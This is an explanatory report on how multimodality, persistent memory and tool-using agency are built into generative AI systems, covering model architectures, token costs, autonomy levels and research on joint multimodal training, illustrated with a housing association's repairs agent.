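# Multimodality, persistent memory and agents in generative AI: how they work and what they mean for planning and deployment

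## What do multimodality, persistent memory and agency each add to a language model?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, grew out of large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a new text. Since 2023 developers have been adding three capabilities to these models. Multimodality lets a model take in and produce media other than text. Persistent memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. Agency lets a system use software tools to carry out a task over several steps, where a plain language model could only describe how to do it. A product can have any one of these without the others, though the newest products tend to have all three.

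### The plain language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

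The network processes tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The number of tokens in a message depends on the language and on the software that splits the text. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reports that a short greeting took 24 tokens in English and 33 in Gujarati, compared with 27 and 145 under the company's previous method.

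Token counts matter because every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can consider at once. The window has to hold the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the answer in progress. Anything outside the window has no effect on the output.

A conversation does not change the model's weights, and the next conversation starts with no information from it. A developer may later train on stored conversations, but that produces a new version of the model for everybody and is a poor way to keep track of one customer's case.

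People rarely use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A model's harness, which Bengio and colleagues call "scaffolding", is the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs it in a loop. Multimodality is mostly a property of the model. Memory and agency depend heavily on the harness, so two products built on the same model can differ greatly in both.

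### The three capabilities in a repairs service

Suppose a housing association runs a repairs agent. Tenants send it photographs and voice messages, it keeps records of past jobs for months, and it books contractors. In October, a tenant in flat 12 sends a picture of a brown stain on the bathroom ceiling and a voice message saying it has come back. The agent's records show that a plumber resealed the bath in the flat above in June. Since the stain has returned, the bath seal was probably not the cause, and the agent books a leak-detection specialist instead of the same plumber.

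A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. Without multimodality, a text-only agent has to rely on what the tenant types, and tenants may not know how to describe a fault. Transcribing the voice message would help only partly. ChatGPT's voice mode used to work that way: one model turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another model read it aloud. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 received no information about tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers. In a repairs service, background noise such as a boiler's rattle may be the best evidence of the fault. The pipeline was also slow, with average delays of 2.8 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds for GPT-4, compared with about a third of a second for GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained as a single model on text, vision and audio.

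Without persistent memory, the agent treats the October message as a first report and books a plumber, who reseals the bath again. An officer could paste the June job into the conversation, provided somebody thinks of it and the text fits in the context window. Early memory features did little more than automate this pasting. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that OpenAI had given the model a tool named "bio" for writing notes, which the system then placed in the context of later conversations without changing the model's weights. Because the notes are stored separately, deleting a chat does not delete them, as OpenAI warns users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). If the tenant mentions an illness in passing and the agent makes a note of it, the note can remain after the message is deleted.

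Without the ability to act, the agent can only give advice, and a member of staff has to read it and make the booking. A tool call, which is a structured request by the model for software to do something, lets the agent make the booking itself. Here the call would name the booking tool and supply the trade, address and time as arguments. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the booking software and puts the result into the context window as input for the next step. As an example from a real product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a research tool, a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside applications such as Google Drive.

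A tool call leaves less room for error than a sentence does. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a benchmark that counts a response as correct only if every tool and parameter matches the reference answer, or if the task needed no call and the model made none. By that standard, a call that sends the right specialist to flat 21 instead of flat 12 is a failure, and the tenant in flat 12 would consider it one too.

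### What counts as an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process and its use of tools. OpenAI's definition is about the result, so a fixed script that consults a model at set points might well meet it. The same script would not meet Anthropic's definition, because the model doesn't determine the steps.

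Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, decline to add another definition. They draw four properties from earlier work and require all of them:

- Autonomy: the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from a user.
- Goal complexity: it breaks a high-level objective into smaller ones. In practice it must reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own, from an instruction that does not spell out the steps.
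- Environmental interaction: it changes things outside the conversation. The test is write access to a computer and the ability to choose among tools.
- Generality: it copes with under-specified instructions and adapts to new tasks.

The repairs agent meets the criteria. It makes bookings without step-by-step direction, and responds to "it has come back" by diagnosing the problem, searching the job history and making an appointment. It also writes to the booking system and handles locks and boilers as well as leaks. It would still not appear in the Index, which for practical reasons includes only general-purpose products available to the public. Staufer and colleagues add that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and do not imply human-like intention.

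The Index's four criteria include neither multimodality nor persistent memory, so a text-only system that starts afresh every morning can qualify. Lassiter and Bent instead use five dimensions, including temporal coherence, which means consistency across memory, context and intent. Their scheme is more useful for work that runs over months, because an agent could meet all four of the Index's criteria in June and again in October, yet send the same plumber to the same stain both times.

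### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most convenient scale, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. The last column applies these levels to an officer in charge of the repairs agent.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the repairs officer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Chooses the contractor and makes the booking, with a summary of past jobs from the agent |
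| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work | Edits the agent's draft plan, phones the tenant, takes over any step at will |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Tells the agent whether the block is due for new pipes; can pause it and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent plans and acts, and stops only at a blocker or a consequential action | Supplies a missing password; approves any job above £500 |
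| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log; can only switch the agent off |

Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to grade risk inside organisations. It traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and compares it with the levels used for driving automation.

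Feng and colleagues' main claim is that the level is a design decision. Their own illustration keeps the model, the tools and the request fixed (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and varies only the user's part. At L3 the agent asks what the user wants from the report; at L4 it picks a format and asks for a yes or no. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and which depends on the tools available. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. (Staufer and colleagues use "agency" more broadly, for all four of their properties together.)

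The claim holds in one direction, since a developer can always instruct a capable agent to ask first. Whether a weak agent can safely act without asking depends on the task, and the test Feng and colleagues propose also depends on capability. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it succeeds. This procedure measures how much help the agent needs. The result is a sensible upper limit on the level a developer should pick, but evaluators cannot use it to determine which level the developer chose.

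The scale is also difficult to apply because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. For the repairs agent, that is the tenant, who has no authority to approve the association's spending. The scale makes sense here only if the "user" is the officer responsible for the work, as in the table.

The levels differ largely in who does the planning, and "planning" has two meanings here. An agent plans when it chooses a sequence of steps and revises it as results come in. For example, it might check the job history, look for a free specialist and then offer the tenant a time. The housing association does deployment planning when it decides what the agent may spend, who monitors it and what happens when it is wrong. The association still has to make those decisions, however well the agent plans its own steps.

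### From 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's history gives a rough chronology, though the dates come from OpenAI's own announcements and other developers released these features on their own schedules. Images and voice came first. In September 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) promised both to Plus and Enterprise customers within two weeks, and suggested uses such as photographing a grill that would not start. GPT-4o followed in May 2024, but at launch OpenAI released only its text and image inputs and text outputs, holding back the new audio for further work.

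OpenAI began a limited test of memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and most paying users that September. The feature relied only on saved notes until April 2025, when OpenAI let it draw on all of a user's past conversations for Plus and Pro subscribers. In June 2025, free users began to get a lighter version that covers recent conversations.

The ability to act took longest to develop. OpenAI tried plugins in 2023, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, but its co-founder Greg Brockman later admitted that they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*). In July 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* announced the first version of ChatGPT that could take actions on the web, though a separate research preview, Operator, could already click and type on websites. The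 new agent had its own virtual computer and had to ask permission before consequential steps such as a purchase. Other companies were building agents too, and Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 products they studied first appeared, or gained major agentic features, in 2024 and 2025.

The 2026 products mainly let agents work longer without supervision. Workspace agents, which OpenAI introduced in April in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), belong to a team and run in the cloud, so they can keep working while users are away. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), can work on a project for hours across a user's files and applications. The Decoder found it hard to tell from the announcement how much of this was new.

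### Why the three go together

Part of the reason is technical. An agent that operates a website made for people has to interpret what is on the screen, so it needs a model that handles images. ChatGPT's first memory was a tool that the model called like any other.

The larger reason is that a mistake can carry over from one capability to the next. Perception supplies observations, memory links them over time, and action gives them consequences. Suppose the repairs agent misreads a shadow in a photograph as damp. In a plain chatbot, that is one wrong sentence, which does harm only if somebody acts on it. Staufer and colleagues likewise distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm through the people who use their output, from agents, which can cause it directly. With memory, the agent saves the mistake as a note, "damp, bathroom, flat 12", and months later treats it as an established fact,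 perhaps without the photograph that would correct it. With the power to book, the agent sends out a contractor, who bills for the visit. The visit then adds a second entry about damp to the job history, even though the flat has no damp.

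## How does one model handle text, images, audio and video together?

A language model does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers. For each token that enters the network, the software looks up a vector in a table, and the network's layers then transform it. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks in which an operation called attention lets each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. None of this arithmetic is specific to words, so if a developer can turn a photograph or a voice message into a sequence of vectors of the right size, the same transformer can process it alongside text.

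Five designs let one model handle text, images, audio and video together. They differ in how much they process the input before it reaches the transformer, and in whether the model can produce images or audio as well as take them in. Producing them is harder because a transformer built for text outputs probabilities over a vocabulary, and images have no such vocabulary.

### An encoder joined to a language model

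Suppose the tenant in flat 12 photographs the stain on the bathroom ceiling. In the most common design, the photograph first goes through an encoder, a separate network that cuts it into square patches and computes a vector for each one. A connector, often a single matrix multiplication, then converts those vectors to the size that the language model uses:

hᵢ = W · E(x)ᵢ

Here x is the photograph, E(x)ᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, and W is the connector's matrix. The result, hᵢ, goes into the sequence like a word's vector. The question "Is this damp?" follows as text tokens, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

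*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the design most multimodal models follow. Developers usually use an existing encoder. For images it is often CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and for audio it may be a speech recogniser such as Whisper.

This design needs relatively little training because both halves already exist, and a developer can sometimes train only the connector. The vision encoder is also a small part of Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) lists 550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, chiefly its weights) for the encoder and about 30 billion for the rest of the model. The developers left the encoder's parameters unchanged while they trained the language model.

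However, the language model can work only with what the encoder passes on. An encoder trained on captions may drop details that captions rarely mention, such as a hairline crack beside the stain. In *Tuna-2*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) list fixed input resolutions and limited access to fine detail among the built-in biases of pretrained encoders. The design also works in only one direction, from pictures to text.

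A model that joins an encoder to a language model counts as "native" if it is then trained on several modalities together. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems that connect an encoder to a frozen language model through a shallow connector. It includes Gemma 4 31B, which has a frozen encoder but a language model trained on images as well as text.

### Images as discrete tokens

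Another solution is to give pictures a vocabulary, using a technique called vector quantisation. A tokeniser network converts each block of the picture into a vector z, then replaces z with the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors, the codebook. The token is that entry's number:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖²

In words, k is the index j of the codebook vector eⱼ closest to z. For example, if a codebook has two entries, e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), a block with the vector (0.9, 0.2) is at squared distances of 0.05 and 1.45 from them, so it becomes token 1. When a decoder network later rebuilds the picture, it receives (1, 0), and the difference of (−0.1, 0.2) is permanently lost.

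Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, works this way. Its tokeniser turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024). The transformer treats these codes as extra vocabulary and trains on them with the same loss as for text, the loss being the number that training tries to reduce:

L_text = −log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and one of 0.9 gives 0.11. The model draws a picture by predicting 1,024 codes in a row, which the decoder then renders. *Emu3* (2024) extended the method to video by predicting the next token in a video sequence.

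Using discrete tokens for images and audio leaves training almost unchanged. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used them to add both media to a family of open Swiss text models. They converted all the media into tokens once, in advance, so no encoder had to run during training. Each chip processed 5,474 tokens a second with mixed media, compared with 5,300 to 5,500 for text alone. The model could also learn from pictures without captions, because the pictures' own tokens serve as prediction targets.

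Converting images to tokens loses detail. The Apertus tokeniser replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes. An uncompressed colour block of that size takes 6,144 bits and a code takes 17, a reduction of roughly 360 times. The tokeniser comes from *Emu3.5* (2025) and needs a quarter of the tokens that its predecessor used for the same picture. Xu and colleagues rebuilt 350 images with both versions, and the newer one scored 2.7 decibels lower on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, with the heaviest losses on charts, medical images and documents. Document understanding was still one of the finished models' stronger areas, so a poor reconstruction does not necessarily mean that a model will struggle to read something like the data plate on a boiler.

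Image generation is also slow. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that Chameleon needed about 30 decoding steps to caption an image and 1,024 to generate one, with two passes through the network for each generation step. An and colleagues later reported that predicting many image tokens in parallel sped up Emu3.5 roughly twentyfold. A model with image tokens can also be limited to producing text, as Xu and colleagues did with Apertus 1.5.

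### Text by prediction, images by diffusion

Most dedicated image generators use diffusion, which produces a picture by removing noise. In training, software takes a real picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step t rises, so that early versions are nearly clean and late ones are nearly pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the step and a condition c such as a caption, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

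L_image = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

For a single pixel with value 0.8, noise of −0.5 and aₜ = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the loss is 0.01. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, trained one transformer on both tasks at once, adding the two losses together:

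L = L_text + λ · L_image

The weight λ sets how much image errors count relative to text errors. Zhou and colleagues set it to 5 after preliminary trials. With a text loss of 2.0 and an image loss of 0.2, the total is 2.0 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.0. Because both tasks adjust the same parameters, a weight that is too high would let image errors dominate training.

The model also handles attention in two ways. A text token can draw only on what came before it, so the model can't use the text it is meant to predict. Patches of one picture have no natural reading order, so each can draw on all the others. When Zhou and colleagues removed this ability from a small version of the model, its Fréchet Inception Distance worsened from 20.3 to 61.3. This score measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. To generate output, the model writes text token by token until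 it produces a marker for the start of an image. The software then appends patches of pure noise, runs 250 denoising steps on all of them together, adds an end marker and returns to generating text.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with Chameleon's method, using the same data and computing budget and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Diffusion reached the same image quality with about a thirty-fourth of the computation, and the same captioning quality with about a fifth. This is good evidence that quantisation required much more computation in 2024, though the comparison used a codebook of 16,384 entries, an eighth the size of the one in Apertus 1.5. Their claim of "no information loss" also needs qualifying, because another network (a variational autoencoder, or VAE) compressed each picture from 196,608 numbers to 8,192 before the transformer received it.

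BAGEL, an open model from 2025, keeps the shared transformer but divides much of it into two sets of parameters, one for understanding and one for generation, connected by a shared attention operation (*G²TR*, 2026). It uses 7 billion of its 14 billion parameters at a time. It also has two visual encoders. One summarizes the content, which is useful for answering questions, and the other preserves the detail needed to edit part of a picture without changing the rest.

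*PixelUMM* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that running both encoders on every picture roughly doubles the number of visual tokens, and the extra tokens pile up over a long conversation. Training is also long. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) reports that BAGEL learned to spell words correctly in its pictures only at some point between 1.5 and 4.5 trillion training tokens.

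### A language model that steers a separate generator

A developer can also use a second network to generate the image. In the simplest arrangement, the language model writes a prompt, and a separate image generator receives only those words. A closer connection gives the generator the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally before converting them into word probabilities. The generator then runs diffusion with the request's hidden states H as its condition c, instead of a caption.

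*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Qwen-Image passes the hidden states from the language model's last layer to the generator. BLIP3-o adds extra positions, called queries, to the sequence, and these learn to collect the information the generator needs. InternVL-U, which *G²TR* also covers, attaches a diffusion component to an existing multimodal language model, for a total of only 4 billion parameters.

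With this arrangement, the developer does not have to retrain the language model to draw, so there is little risk of weakening its skill with text. The drawback is that only information contained in the vectors passed to the generator can influence the picture. Niu and colleagues call this shallow fusion, in contrast to BAGEL's deep fusion, where text and image tokens share attention throughout the network. Suppose the repairs agent has to mark the suspected leak on the tenant's photograph. The generator needs the exact layout of the tiles, which a handful of vectors that amount to "bathroom ceiling, brown stain, left of the light" will not supply. Developers can send the original picture to the generator by a separate route, but this makes the system more complicated.

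### Working straight from pixels

The newest designs remove the encoder. Gemma 4 12B cuts a picture into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and uses one matrix multiplication to turn each patch's 6,912 colour values into a vector for the transformer. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, this step needs 35 million parameters, while the encoder in the family's larger models has 550 million. The model also receives sound in raw form.

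Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder, but its early layers seem to have learned to do the work of one. Harwath and colleagues gave the model the same speech recordings with different texts and pictures alongside, and compared the vectors inside the network. The vectors for each recording hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers. They then ran each modality through those early layers separately and combined them afterwards. On 1,142 questions written to require both a picture and a recording, accuracy was the same as when the model processed everything together from the start. This weakens the argument that the design helps by letting modalities mix from the first layer. Developers may also be using training compute to relearn what an off-the-shelf encoder would have given them.

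*Tuna-2* has the cleanest test of whether a pretrained encoder is worth using. Liu and colleagues built two versions of a model on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, one with the encoder and one without. The version with the encoder learned faster at first. After full training, the version without it scored higher on nine of twelve tests of image understanding, tied on one and was slightly behind on two. Its lead was largest on a broad test of combined skills (51.7 against 46.7) and was also clear on counting objects (81.7 against 77.8). Liu and colleagues write that it "consistently" did better, which slightly overstates these results, but its advantage on fine detail looks real.

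Results outside that experiment are less clear. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) says encoder-free models have narrowed the gap to the leading encoder-based ones, which implies that a gap remained. In speech translation, Gemma 4 12B, which has no audio encoder, scored about the same as E4B, a smaller model in the same family that has one (42.5 against 41.0 from French, 41.9 against 42.0 from German).

Some encoder-free models also generate. *Tuna-2*, PixelUMM and *SenseNova-U1* (2026) all produce pictures directly as pixels, using a relative of diffusion called flow matching. In PixelUMM, which also handles video, the network receives a blend of a clean picture and noise, predicts the clean picture, and trains on a loss with three terms:

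L = λ_text · L_text + λ_image · L_image + λ_video · L_video

The weights in the final joint stage of training were 1, 10 and 30. Learning from pixels is difficult, and larger patches make it harder. Wei and colleagues trained one version with 16-pixel patches and another with 32-pixel patches. The larger patches fit four times as many pictures into the same number of tokens, but that version still learned more slowly.

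### Speech tokens, and listening while speaking

A microphone recording is a list of pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 or 24,000 a second. That is far too many to give each its own token, so software groups them. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes how Gemma 4 12B turns every 640 measurements into one vector, which covers 40 milliseconds and gives 25 tokens a second. Such vectors work well for audio input. If a model also generates speech, developers often prefer discrete codes, because the model can predict them the same way it predicts words, and a decoder then turns the codes into sound. Apertus 1.5 uses discrete codes, at 40 a second, although it does not generate audio.

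Using one code per slice of sound loses a lot of information, so many systems use several codebooks in succession, a method called residual vector quantisation. The first codebook gives a rough match e₍₁₎ for the vector z, the second matches the leftover z − e₍₁₎, the third matches what is still left, and so on, so that z ≈ e₍₁₎ + e₍₂₎ + e₍₃₎ + ⋯. In the toy example above, a second codebook would have recovered most of the lost (−0.1, 0.2). The extra precision complicates prediction because each moment now has several tokens, which the model has to interleave. Xu and colleagues chose a tokeniser with a single codebook for that reason.

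Most voice assistants wait for a pause, process the request and then reply. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, as people can on a telephone line. It divides time into short steps, and at each step it takes in tokens for the latest slice of the user's voice and produces tokens for its own. Silence has tokens too, so the model stays quiet by predicting them. If a tenant interrupts with "no, the other bathroom", those sounds enter the context at the next step, and the model can stop talking without separate software to detect the interruption.

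Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, was an early system of this type. It keeps one stream of audio tokens for the user and another for its own speech. Its tokeniser, Mimi, uses residual quantisation, and An and colleagues explain that training also forces the early tokens to match the output of a model that had already learned the structure of speech. The early tokens therefore carry more of what the speaker said, while the later ones carry more of how it sounded.

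A more recent model, MiniCPM-o 4.5 (February 2026), applies the idea to video as well. According to An and colleagues, it lines up incoming sound and pictures with outgoing text and speech on a single timeline, token by token, and can start speaking when something in view changes. A tenant could point a phone at the boiler and hear a comment when a warning light comes on, without asking a question.

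Careful reasoning takes time, and a pause of several seconds that is normal in a chat window is awkward in a spoken conversation. One remedy is to split the work between a large "Thinker" that reasons and a small "Talker" that produces the speech. Qwen3-Omni predicts several audio codes at the same time, which is another way to reduce the delay.

### What an image or a video costs in tokens

All of these tokens take up space in the same context window. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Many models merge each group of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 1,024 tokens. A video at the same resolution needs that many tokens for every frame.

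| Input | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, 16-pixel patches | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| The same photograph after 2 × 2 merging | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| One-minute voice message, 25 tokens a second | 60 × 25 | 1,500 |
| Ten minutes of video, 1 frame a second, 256 tokens a frame | 600 × 256 | 153,600 |
| Soundtrack of that video, 25 tokens a second | 600 × 25 | 15,000 |
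| One hour of the same video, without sound | 3,600 × 256 | 921,600 |

Ten minutes of video therefore takes as many tokens as 150 photographs. At that rate, a little over 17 minutes of video would fill Apertus 1.5's context window of 262,144 tokens.

Some of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The computation for attention grows faster because attention compares tokens in pairs, so 150 times as many tokens means 22,500 times as many pairs. Developers reduce this computation by restricting attention in most layers to nearby tokens, as Gemma 4 12B does in five layers out of six.

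The cost depends on how often the model processes the tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million input tokens, a single question about the ten-minute video costs about 15 cents. An agent that takes 20 steps and resends the whole video each time would use just over 3 million tokens and cost about three dollars, or less if the provider discounts reused computation. A housing association with thousands of repairs a month would need to budget for the agent, while the cost of single questions would be trivial.

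Savings have to come from somewhere, and each takes away a different kind of evidence:

- Fewer tokens per frame. Gemma 4's encoder models let the user choose a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 tokens for an image. Applied to every frame, that range would put the ten-minute video anywhere between 42,000 and 672,000 tokens. The low setting is enough to recognise a kitchen but may not be enough to read a meter.
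- Uneven spending. An and colleagues describe a component in InternVL-3.5 that gives 256 tokens to detailed regions and 64 to plain background, which halves the total. It works as long as the faint stain doesn't count as background.
- Merging over time. PixelUMM packs four consecutive frames into each set of tokens. At 448 by 448 pixels and four frames a second, that comes to 784 tokens a second, the same as a single unmerged frame. Kimi K2.5 averages neighbouring frames, which suits a slow walk through a flat better than a flickering light.
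- Fewer frames. At one frame a second, a pilot light that goes out for half a second can fall between two frames and leave no trace in the input.

Some systems can handle recordings that last hours without fitting everything into the context window. InternLM-XComposer2.5 stores compressed video in a separate memory and retrieves parts of it when a question arrives. Kimi K2.5 can divide a long video among many sub-agents that work in parallel.

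Generating video takes even more computation. PixelUMM's longest clips last four seconds at 24 frames a second. At 512 by 512 pixels, one such clip is 24,576 tokens, and the model has to refine all of them together over repeated denoising steps.

### What current models accept and produce

Taking media in is now common, and producing it is much less so. The table gives a selection of models with published designs.

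| Model | Accepts | Produces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Text, images, audio | Text | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Harwath and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | Text, images, video | Text | An and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Omni | Text, images, audio, video | Text, audio | An and colleagues |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Text, images, audio, video | Text, audio | An and colleagues |
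| LongCat-Next | Text, images, audio | Text, images, audio | An and colleagues |
| PixelUMM | Text, images, video | Text, images, video | Wei and colleagues |

No model in the table produces all four modalities. Models in the same family can also differ in which inputs they accept, so the exact model has to be specified. In Gemma 4, the 12B model and the two smallest accept audio, but the two largest do not.

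These are also not the strongest models available. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* reproduces a June 2026 ranking by human raters in which the closed model Claude Fable 5 came first and Gemma 4 31B came 43rd. An and colleagues surveyed only models whose architecture they could verify, which leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Harwath and colleagues say that all three process text together with sound and pictures, but they refer only to model families, and a buyer needs to know whether a particular version can do this.

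A product's features do not reveal its design. An app that draws may use one transformer for everything, or a language model that sends a prompt to an image generator. A voice feature may use one model that receives the sound itself, or a chain of models like ChatGPT's original voice mode, which would lose the rattle of a tenant's boiler.

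## Does learning several media together make a model better at each?

A model that handles several media saves a developer from building several models. Many developers also expect that learning the media together will make the model better at each, especially if it is a unified multimodal model, which both interprets and generates more than one modality. A model trained to draw bathroom ceilings must have learned something about how they look, and might use that to recognise a stain. Likewise, a model that can answer questions about ceilings should draw them more accurately.

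The opposing prediction is that learning to generate images and learning to answer questions interfere with each other. In a model such as Transfusion, which trains on a text loss and an image loss together, a change that reduces one loss can increase the other, and training usually favors the larger term. A network also has a fixed number of weights, so any weights used for generating images are unavailable for answering questions.

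Both predictions are partly right. Skill carries over fairly reliably from language and image understanding to drawing, and much less reliably in the other direction. Even a model with both skills often can't express in one medium what it has learned in the other.

### Training the skills together and apart

In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, some only to understand pictures, some only to draw them, and others to do both. None had a pretrained image encoder, so everything a version learned about pictures came from this training. The researchers also varied which weights processed the pictures.

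| Weights used for pictures | Training | Reading documents and charts | Drawing what the prompt specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for text | Separate | 72.0 | 51.2 |
| The same as for text | Joint | 72.1 | 51.0 |
| A branch of their own | Separate | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| A branch of their own | Joint | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| A branch for drawing only | Joint | 72.1 | 64.0 |

With shared weights, joint training slightly improved understanding, mostly on spatial and other vision-centred tests (60.7 to 61.8). Drawing got worse, mainly in appearance. Its score on HPSv3, which estimates which pictures people prefer, fell from 7.05 to 5.92. With a separate branch for all pictures, drawing improved and understanding got worse. Wu and colleagues think the skill closer to the pretrained language weights dominates when weights are shared and loses that advantage when pictures have their own branch.

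The last design did well at both skills, which shows that one model can be good at both. It doesn't show that either skill improved because of the other, since the design was trained only in a joint version and a fifth of its training mixture was an extra task, restoring partly masked pictures.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Language Modeling* that starting from a pretrained language model also makes it hard to tell what the joint training contributed. They trained a model from scratch on text, pictures and video, and found minimal interference and some gains.

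Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, also trained models from scratch, and measured the effect of each kind of data on the other skills separately. When they held picture data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of ordinary text, every group of picture-understanding scores rose, and so did the quality of generated pictures. Extra picture-understanding data also improved picture generation but slightly lowered language scores. Extra picture-generation data neither helped nor hurt language or picture understanding. Because the larger mixtures also meant more training in total, these results are evidence that skill carries over, but not that dividing a fixed training budget among several kinds of data produces a better model.

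Subject matter also makes a difference. Wu and colleagues paired geometry problems with drawing geometric diagrams, and the model got better at geometry and at general mathematics. Pairing understanding tasks with drawing tasks improved both skills for vector graphics and for three-dimensional space. A repairs model might therefore gain more from learning to draw pipe layouts than landscapes, although these experiments did not test this.

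### Does the ability to draw help a model answer questions?

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, tested finished models. They collected 3,000 questions about pictures, chosen because drawing could plausibly help with them: mazes, geometry, charts, visual illusions and so on. They then compared more than 20 unified models with models that read pictures but can't produce them. The measure is a subtraction:

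Gain = accuracy of the unified model − accuracy of its baseline

Of the 17 unified models with results for answering directly, without drawing first, 13 scored below their baselines. Five of the 17 were developed from Qwen-VL models and had baselines from the same series. All five lost accuracy, by 1.5 to 7.8 percentage points, though OneCAT-3B's baseline was more than twice its size. BAGEL gained 2.5 points, but it was developed from a text model, so Wen and colleagues had to choose a separately developed image-reading model as its baseline. Their results table lists identical scores for JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL in all seven categories, which looks like a copying error, but most models lost accuracy even when those two are excluded.

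Many of the models could also draw a picture and then use it to answer. That usually reduced accuracy, because errors in the picture led to errors in the answer. The exceptions were tasks with several spatial steps. BAGEL solved 2.1% of mazes directly and 28.1% when it drew its progress, and its score on sliding puzzles rose from 0.9% to 19.5%. Ovis-U1's score on sliding puzzles, however, fell from 33.4% to 0.7%. Wen and colleagues describe the gains on such tasks as consistent, but three of the seven models they list got worse on sliding puzzles.

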